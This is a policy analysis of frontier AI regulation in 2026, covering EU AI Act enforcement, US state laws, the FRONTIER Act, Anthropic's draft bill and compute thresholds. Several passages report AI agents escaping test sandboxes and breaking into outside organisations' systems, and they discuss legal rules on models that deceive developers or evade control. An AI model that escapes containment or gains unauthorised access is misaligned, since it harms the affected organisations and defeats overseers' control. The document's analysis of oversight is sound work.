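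The much more detailed *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers did. Without that power, a company could study the official tests and prepare its next model to pass them. These terms address a common weakness of outside testing, which is that the developer decides how much the tester can see.

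The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with the developer, and whether they have had contracts with any provider during at least the previous 12 months. Experienced testers often work for developers under contract, so a strict reading of the second condition would leave the Commission fewer people to choose from.

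Under Article 93, the Commission can request mitigation measures if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Where necessary and appropriate, it can also request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply with these requests. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding and accept as resolving the matter.

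The Commission's closest power to a veto before release is an interim measure, which can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings open. The Commission may use it when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and at least initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. It cannot use this power merely because a model is dangerous.

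Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million. For a large technology company, the maximum could be billions of euros. For a new laboratory with no sales, it is €15 million, a small fraction of the roughly $125 million in computing power that a run of 10^26 operations costs. Losing access to European customers would also be a weaker threat to a company that has none. The sanctions are therefore weakest against rich newcomers, which a revenue threshold also tends to miss.

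Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It must normally act within five years of the conduct.

### No inspectors in the training cluster

None of these powers lets officials enter a data centre to see what its chips are doing. *Section 5*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists seven articles on supervising general-purpose models, which cover monitoring, alerts, documents, evaluations, corrective measures and procedural rights, but not inspection.

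Some of the rules come close to overseeing the training cluster itself. A developer's technical documentation must describe the training process, the computing resources and the energy consumed. The AI Office can use it to compare chip-based and parameter-based estimates of training compute, as Erben and colleagues recommend. The cybersecurity duty covers physical infrastructure, so officials can ask how a company guards its buildings. A tester with access to the infrastructure hosting a model may reach some of the machines that trained it, but that access is meant for evaluating a known model and gives no general view of the site's other workloads.

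The Digital Omnibus lets AI Office staff enter a company's premises, examine records, question employees and seal rooms, with police help if the company obstructs them. This inspection power applies to AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. It does not extend to the duties for the model itself or to premises outside the EU. The four sites that had the computing power of 500,000 H100s at the end of May 2026 are all in the United States.

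The Commission depends on developers to declare their training runs. It can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if it learns about the model by other means, and the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. The Commission would not know about a hidden run in an American data centre unless someone reported it or the resulting model reached the European market.

### Enforcement since August 2026

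The powers to investigate and fine took effect on 2 August 2026. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received requests, and developers in the upper tier received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, describes two tracks, one on the safety of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency.

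The requests came after a summer when AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of outside organisations during tests. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Google later disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

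In September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office had asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents that the office found insufficient. Insufficient information is one of the grounds for an official evaluation under Article 92. No fine, restriction or recall appears to have followed by early December.

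Staffing limits what the office can do. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That is about one person for each company that received a request in August, and evaluating a single frontier model takes specialists in several fields. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the office adequate resources but sets no number.

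The incidents also raised the question of whether the Act applies to a model that its developer is still testing. Zhang Ying's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argues that it may not. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A model that breaks out of a test may therefore fall outside the duties on evaluation, incident reporting and security, even if it is more dangerous than any model on sale.

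The Commission has some grounds for reading the duties more broadly. The duty to notify can begin before training ends, and the duty to mitigate covers risks that arise during development. The Commission also treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a service the company sells, or in ways that affect people's rights in the EU. None of this clearly covers a model that a company uses only for research, and in its own FAQ, the Commission describes notification as applying to models "to be placed on the EU market".

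Officials can still question a company about the safeguards on models it already sells, and may learn a good deal about its internal testing from the answers. But if the narrower reading is correct, a developer could train a model far above 10^25 operations and keep it for internal research without taking on the upper-tier duties. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

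## State laws and federal bills in the United States

After President Trump revoked the Biden order, three states passed laws that partly fill the gap. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. These laws require developers to publish safety rules and follow them. SB 53 does not give any official the power to stop a model, even a dangerous one, and much of the 2026 debate in Congress was about who should have that power.

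### Three state laws with the same triggers

Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), his office promised that the law would protect the public while continuing to spur innovation. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later training, which Heim and Koessler would have left out.

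Illinois followed with SB 315 on 7 July 2026. The bill borrows many of its core duties from California and New York, according to a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The New York deadline and fine given here come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
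|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the main duties from 2028 |
| Compute trigger | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue trigger for heavier duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
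| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $3 million per violation |

A developer cannot easily avoid these laws by moving its offices. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which in practice means every major frontier developer worldwide.

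### How a revenue test creates a second tier

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" by compute alone. A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

An ordinary frontier developer has light duties. With each new model, it must publish a short report with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also write and publish a safety framework, add summaries of its risk assessments to each model's report, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, about any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The law firm Cooley (2026) finds the same division between ordinary and large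 developers in the Illinois Act.

SB 53's fines also apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that failed to report an incident would break the law without risking a civil penalty under it.

This arrangement spares well-funded companies with few sales as well as companies with little money. Suppose a start-up raises $2 billion, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in 2027 and starts selling it in 2028. The computing power would cost about $375 million at the rental price used earlier. If the company's sales reach $600 million in 2028, it becomes a large frontier developer in January 2029, at least a year after it trained the model. The California legislature acknowledged the problem in its findings, warning that models from smaller companies may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation.

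Revenue has the advantage that outsiders can often check it against published accounts. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, and to favour definitions that outsiders can verify.

### Frameworks, incidents and fines

A large developer's framework must explain how the company decides that a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, what it does about them, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it uses outside assessors. The law lets the company write its own rules on these points, but once the company has published them, the attorney general can sue it for breaking them.

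That gives a developer a reason to promise little, since modest commitments are easier to keep. The main check is publicity, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, defends this approach as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

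SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Both federal proposals discussed below use the same casualty and damage figures.

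California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, compared with 72 hours in New York. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, SB 53 requires them to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an AI agent escaped a test and broke into another company's servers, as an OpenAI agent did to Hugging Face in 2026, the event would not count on either ground if nobody was hurt. The developer might still have to report it if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

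The fines are small for the companies concerned. One million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue of a company that barely counts as large, and less than 1% of the computing cost of a training run of 10^26 operations. The EU could fine the same company up to €15 million.

Employees are another source of information. California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger, and those staff can sue. It also requires an anonymous internal channel, monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the same three requirements in Illinois's law but wrongly describes them as going further than California's. According to the same briefing, New York has no whistleblower provisions.

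### The annual audit in Illinois

A large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The Illinois law will be the first in the United States to require this. Davis Wright Tremaine lists detailed rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor and developer may not have financial ties.

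Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the auditor as checking compliance with the Act's framework requirements. A company that promised a weak test and ran it as promised would therefore probably pass.

Illinois legislators also had to consider whether there were enough qualified auditors. Representative Daniel Didech was comfortable keeping the audit requirement because small specialist firms were already emerging and the large international accounting firms could do the work, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Lawmakers still delayed the start of the requirement from 2027 to 2028. Accountants have long checked whether companies followed their written procedures, but judging a test for biological weapons capability takes scientific expertise, which the Illinois audit may not require.

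### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

In Congress, the most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party. The bill's text, US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds two higher tiers that depend on money:

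| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending over 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | A public report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | A published safety framework, an annual independent audit, registration, and regular summaries of risk from internal use |
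| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis, puts roughly five companies in the top tier. The small number is part of the FRONTIER Act's political appeal. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin stresses that the bill leaves start-ups alone.

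The bill's spending test would cover a rich newcomer sooner than the state laws do. The bill requires developers to check their status on the first day of every month. If the start-up in the earlier example had spent $1 billion, it would become a large frontier developer the month after its sales passed $50 million, and its main duties would begin 90 days later. But developers must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $300 million in annual AI spending would also be in the lowest tier, although California treats it as large.

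The bill would give large developers less freedom over their frameworks than SB 53 does, because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment. It also drops the condition that someone must be hurt before a developer has to report stolen weights or a loss of control. Erin Houchin, another Republican sponsor, had in mind an advanced system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

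Commerce could raise the thresholds as technology advances but could not lower them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises this limit, which matters in the 2026 dispute between supporters of thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26.

### Licensing the people who check

The bill's annual audit resembles the one in Illinois. A large developer chooses and pays an auditor to check whether the developer has followed its own framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the result.

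Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. A new under secretary at Commerce would license these organisations after approving their methods and confirming their independence from the AI industry. The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It would report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not soften the findings before officials saw them. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have seven days to give an opinion on the plan.

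Under the bill, "good enough" means that the developer has reduced risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. A model that promised great medical advances could therefore pass with more risk than a less useful one. The verifier would have to weigh benefits that the developer is well placed to describe against disasters that have never happened, and two competent organisations could easily disagree.

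The bill penalises a developer for failing to respond to a report or for misrepresenting what it has done, but not directly for rejecting the verifier's advice. Commerce could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Without those rules, a company could openly continue with safeguards that its verifier considered inadequate, as long as the danger was not imminent.

The threat of losing their licence is meant to stop verifiers from going easy on their clients. Commerce must revoke the licence of any verifier whose verified models turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to act. Lawsuits would be a much weaker threat, because the bill shields licensed verifiers from liability for catastrophic harm unless they commit wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

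The Foundation for American Innovation supports this system because it draws on the expertise and capacity of private specialists while Commerce sets the standards. The argument is fairly strong on capacity, given how few evaluators the EU's AI Office has, but weaker on independence. If only five companies need a verifier, a verifier that loses one client may lose most of its income, and a developer is free to replace a strict verifier with a more lenient one. The bill leaves detailed rules on conflicts of interest and funding to Commerce, and it asks the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, to report every year on whether the market is working.

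### Replacing the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of laws the bill targets. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and apply general laws on fraud or civil rights. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since they fall outside the three areas.

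Developers would gain a single set of rules, and the public would gain licensed verifiers, which no state provides. The exchange is less attractive in the first year because the bill sets no later start date for overriding state laws, while the federal framework and audit duties would begin a year after enactment. California could lose its power to enforce published frameworks up to a year before the federal duties began.

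The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and *US HB9925* (2026), a page on the legislation tracker LegiScan, showed no further action as of September 2026. On 30 November, Stanton reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) that federal AI legislation had largely stalled. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and their leaders have called for an AI bill, though the White House may resist one. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs.

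### Anthropic's draft and its critics

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It too would override state laws on frontier AI and rely on outside evaluators, but it would give the Commerce Department far less authority over evaluators and models. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison.

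| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may assess the leading developers | Organisations that Commerce has licensed | Evaluators who register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Standards for assessors | Commerce sets them | Commerce has no power to set them |
| Deadline for reporting an imminent danger | 72 hours after finding it | 72 hours after completing the assessment |
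| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce, by order | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| State powers to suspend a model | Outside the override | Barred |

*Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) is the source for the reporting deadline. If the wording is as reported, an evaluator who found a danger in the first week of a two-month assessment could wait until the end to tell the government.

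Under Anthropic's AI safety bill, a court could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These thresholds drew criticism, but the FRONTIER Act uses the same ones, with a somewhat longer list of dangers that includes chemical and nuclear weapons.

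Anthropic's proposal and the FRONTIER Act's rule for annual audits would both let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The critics' objection to the lack of licensing is stronger. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A developer choosing among self-certified evaluators would have good commercial reasons to pick an undemanding one, and the Commerce Department would have no licence to revoke.

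Hashim reports that a court deciding whether to block a model would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm an order would cause the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a model than under existing law. Nat Purser of the AI auditing organisation AVERI adds that a federal law replacing state rules should at least be able to evolve. Under Anthropic's draft, any stronger standard would need another act of Congress.

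Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and the risks of automating AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft translated Anthropic's published policy framework but left out some things the company wanted. He promised to revise the override so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. He defended the casualty and damage figures as California's own but accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them. He argued that the power to block a model is substantial and needs a guard against abuse, but conceded that the bar for using it "can't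 be so high that the power never gets used".

Anthropic has given different accounts of how well the draft represents its policy. In October a spokesperson told Politico that the draft represented the proposals in the company's framework. On 7 December Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that he had not read the text and that the team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). The draft's caution about the Commerce Department is consistent with Anthropic's earlier position. In July the company objected to giving the department an ongoing power to block models under a planned Senate bill, according to sources cited in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)...*.

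### Who may stop a model, and on what evidence

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted access to AI models without a dedicated law. Citing national security, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic then shut both models off for every customer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export control law that raised legal questions about whether the government can decide who uses an AI system.

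The FRONTIER Act would create a formal emergency procedure under which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover developers in all three tiers, including laboratories with no revenue.

Suppose the secretary makes a preliminary judgement that a model is dangerous and serves a provisional order on 1 March. The order takes effect at once. Before issuing it, the secretary must normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, Commerce must decide by 10 April, and the secretary must show at the hearing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest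 unless the secretary replaces it with a final one based on written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

Until the order became final, the developer could challenge it in court only on constitutional grounds. A judge could then overturn it if it were arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The judge would assess whether the secretary had made a reasoned decision within the law, and might have to uphold the order even if they would have decided differently.

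Both proposals therefore put the burden of proof on the government. The secretary could stop a model first and justify the order afterwards under the FRONTIER Act, whereas Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to persuade a court before stopping one. Until the dispute was settled, a mistake would mainly hurt the developer and its customers under the FRONTIER Act, and the people the model might harm under Anthropic's draft.

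Mowshowitz argues that a government must be able to take a model down before debating it, because some AI disasters could be irreversible. This argument is persuasive for an emergency, particularly when the order expires in 45 days. Anthropic's fear of abuse is also reasonable, since a company could lose weeks of sales before any court examined the evidence, and the June order shows that an administration may act suddenly. A court that could act within hours would address much of both concerns. Cimino compared Anthropic's approach to the law on urgent workplace dangers, and Mowshowitz points out that this law lets a court issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer.

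To prevent abuse, the FRONTIER Act makes its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But an administration could give a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign nationals, and argue that the limit did not apply. Cimino said that Anthropic's draft would also leave export controls and other national security powers in place. Neither text would clearly prevent another order like the one in June.

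Both proposals also depend on evidence that the government would get largely from others. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier who found an imminent danger at a top-tier developer would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. For smaller developers, Commerce would rely mainly on company reports, incident notices and whistleblowers. Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to make its own case, separate from the evaluator's findings, although Mowshowitz expects the evaluator to be the government's only observer inside the company.

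Neither proposal lets the government hold a model back because tests were inconclusive, so some dangerous models would probably be released before anyone could prove the danger. A law could instead require developers to prove that a model was safe before releasing it. That would stop more dangerous models, but it would also delay many harmless ones, because safety is hard to prove convincingly with current tests.

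California may soon go further than either federal proposal. On 7 December 2026 Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, with the state's attorney general as a co-sponsor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises it as SB 53 with stronger enforcement, evaluators embedded in the companies and a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. The bill also has a section on emergency shutdowns. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as written, California would lose the embedded evaluators, because the federal override covers outside auditing, but it might keep a power to shut models down. State officials would then have to decide when to use that power without advice from evaluators inside the company.

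## The 2026 dispute over where to set the threshold

In 2026 American legislators began to argue about whether 10^26 operations was still the right threshold. The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act all use that figure. The EU uses 10^25, and California's AB 1 would lower the state's threshold to match. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, finds that governments have converged on how to regulate developers but still differ on the size of model they cover.

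Descriptions of the frontier have quickly become outdated. In March 2025 *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treated 10^25 operations as the frontier and 10^26 as a level above it. By November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, put the leading models at roughly 10^27. A disclosure from Anthropic suggests that a threshold of 10^26 still does not cover every leading model, even though Sacks's figure is about ten times higher.

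### Frontier models trained below 10^26

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributed much of the gain in ability to better algorithms, but did not give totals for individual models.

These models stayed below the threshold even though Anthropic could afford to exceed it, since a run of 10^26 operations costs little more than 1% of what the company spends on computing power in a quarter. Anthropic evidently found better uses for its chips than one very large run per model. Yet in early 2025 it had said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger, according to a correction reproduced by Willison (2025).

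The statement matters legally because California's SB 53 requires a company to publish a report with a new model only if that model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training one such model brings Anthropic under the law as a company. But it could still release a model that advanced the frontier without having to publish a report, if efficient training kept that model below the threshold. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might not be covered.

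Without compute totals, nobody outside the company can tell how far the threshold would have to move. Lowering it to 10^25 operations would easily cover a model trained with 8 × 10^25, but one trained with 9 × 10^24 would still escape. The legal total also depends on what a law counts. The EU, for example, includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data. One reason to believe McCandlish's account is that it invites legislators to regulate models that now escape them. But it also flatters Anthropic's researchers, and outsiders can't easily check how much of the gain came from algorithms.

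All of this is consistent with the argument for compute as a first filter, which is that more compute makes a stronger model when the algorithm stays the same. Algorithms have changed, but American legislators have kept the threshold from President Biden's 2023 order.

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

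### California's review and the incident its law left out

California published a review of its AI safety laws on 18 November 2026, less than eleven months after SB 53 took effect. Its Government Operations Agency wrote the review with advice from four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the review recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also recommends wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown.

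None of the recommendations in that announcement gives a compute figure. Baseline standards for "all AI companies" would make the 10^26 threshold less important, because a company would have some duties however little compute it used. The state would still need a way to decide which companies get the expensive forms of oversight, since it could not independently test every model that software companies train. AB 1, introduced three weeks later, uses a threshold of 10^25 to do this. Mowshowitz says that AB 1 and a companion measure carry out the review's recommendations and in some places go further.

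The governor's office presented the review as a response to dozens of incidents in which models had escaped their test environments. In the best known, OpenAI models escaped an internal security test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Asking whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report this incident helps show how much the threshold matters.

KQED concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report the escape, for two reasons unrelated to compute. Nobody was hurt, so the escape was not reportable as a loss of control. The law's separate rule on models that deceive their developers excludes evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour, and KQED reads the exclusion as covering OpenAI's test. That reading might have been harder to defend if the state had challenged it, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill and did not mean the models to defeat the company's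 own containment. But a developer deciding whether to file a report could reasonably have relied on it.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would therefore not have made this incident reportable. A wider definition of an incident might have, but SB 53's incident duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model trained with half that amount could break out of a test and injure someone without triggering them. California would have to change both the definition and the threshold to ensure that developers report escapes by efficiently trained models.

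In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat two design choices as open: which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious as models improve. Even under a perfect reporting duty, developers would have to tell only the state's Office of Emergency Services, because SB 53 does not require them to inform the public. KQED points out that nobody in government knows how often models have escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it.

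### Would 10^25 burden small developers?

Sacks objected to a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs on 30 November 2026, after Dario Amodei had appealed for federal safety legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the leading models use about a hundred times as much compute, so a rule written for them would also reach developers of much weaker systems. He also argued that the rule could protect the largest companies from competition, because a rich laboratory can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than a small firm.

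If the largest training runs use about 10^27 operations, the hundredfold gap in compute is real, but McCandlish's disclosure shows that it is a poor measure of the gap in ability. Some Claude models that advanced the frontier used fewer than 10^26 operations, less than ten times the proposed threshold. To cover models like these, a legislature would have to lower the current threshold or add a trigger other than compute.

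Sacks's argument about costs is stronger, although the costs depend on what developers are required to do. A company that has used 10^25 operations has already spent $12.5 million on computing power, so a short public report of the kind SB 53 requires from smaller developers is a minor expense. An annual audit or an outside evaluator working inside the company would be a serious expense, particularly if the firm has a few dozen employees and its model is two years behind the best.

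The usual reply is that a law can exempt small companies directly, as California's SB 53 does. Legislators added a revenue test of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to a 2025 California Assembly analysis of the bill. Later amendments exempted more companies by raising the test to $500 million, according to a second Assembly analysis. The same amendments removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, and they made the law harder to update by removing the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer.

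*To Help AI Startups Compete Use Revenue Based Thresholds*, from a16z, a venture capital firm with an interest in keeping its start-ups exempt, makes a similar case, arguing that revenue picks out the firms best able to bear heavy regulation. If a start-up investor would accept a revenue test, then Sacks's objection mostly supports adding one and does little to show that the compute threshold must stay at 10^26. Mowshowitz says that AB 1's meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier laboratories, and he expects the bill to put them at a disadvantage. Sacks's objection has more force against the EU's upper tier, because that tier has no revenue test.

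A revenue exemption would still cover a well-funded newcomer with no sales. A test based on spending would close that gap and protect most small firms. A company that has committed $1 billion to AI development is not the kind of business Sacks was defending.

### How many models each threshold would cover

The European Commission said in 2024 that its upper tier affected only "a handful" of companies. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning in April 2025, is the best forecast for testing that claim. The table gives their median estimate and 90% range for the number of models above each threshold. The first three rows count every model released by the end of the year, while the last counts only that year's new models.

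| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 operations | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 operations | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 operations | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

Cumulative totals overstate a regulator's workload, because developers retire old models. Subtracting each year's median total from the next year's gives a rough count of new models. About 32 models would pass 10^25 operations during 2026, and about 17 would pass 10^26. In 2028 the figures would be about 48 and 34. Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 would add around 15 new models a year throughout the period. If the threshold stayed at 10^26, the number of new models above it each year would grow by about as much between 2026 and 2028.

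The Commission's "handful" referred to companies. If each covered developer released four such models a year, 32 models would come from eight companies and 48 from twelve. "A handful" would then accurately describe the developers above 10^26 in 2026 and slightly understate the number above 10^25. By 2028 it would no longer describe the developers above 10^25. A well-staffed regulator could still oversee twelve companies, but an EU evaluation unit of 36 people perhaps could not.

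For their forecast, Kumar and Manning assumed that the compute available for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year, and that developers would use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% after that. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In their simulations, the largest run of each year uses between about 5% and 50% of all training compute. The result is sensitive to this share because a run that uses half the compute leaves less for other models, so fewer models pass the threshold.

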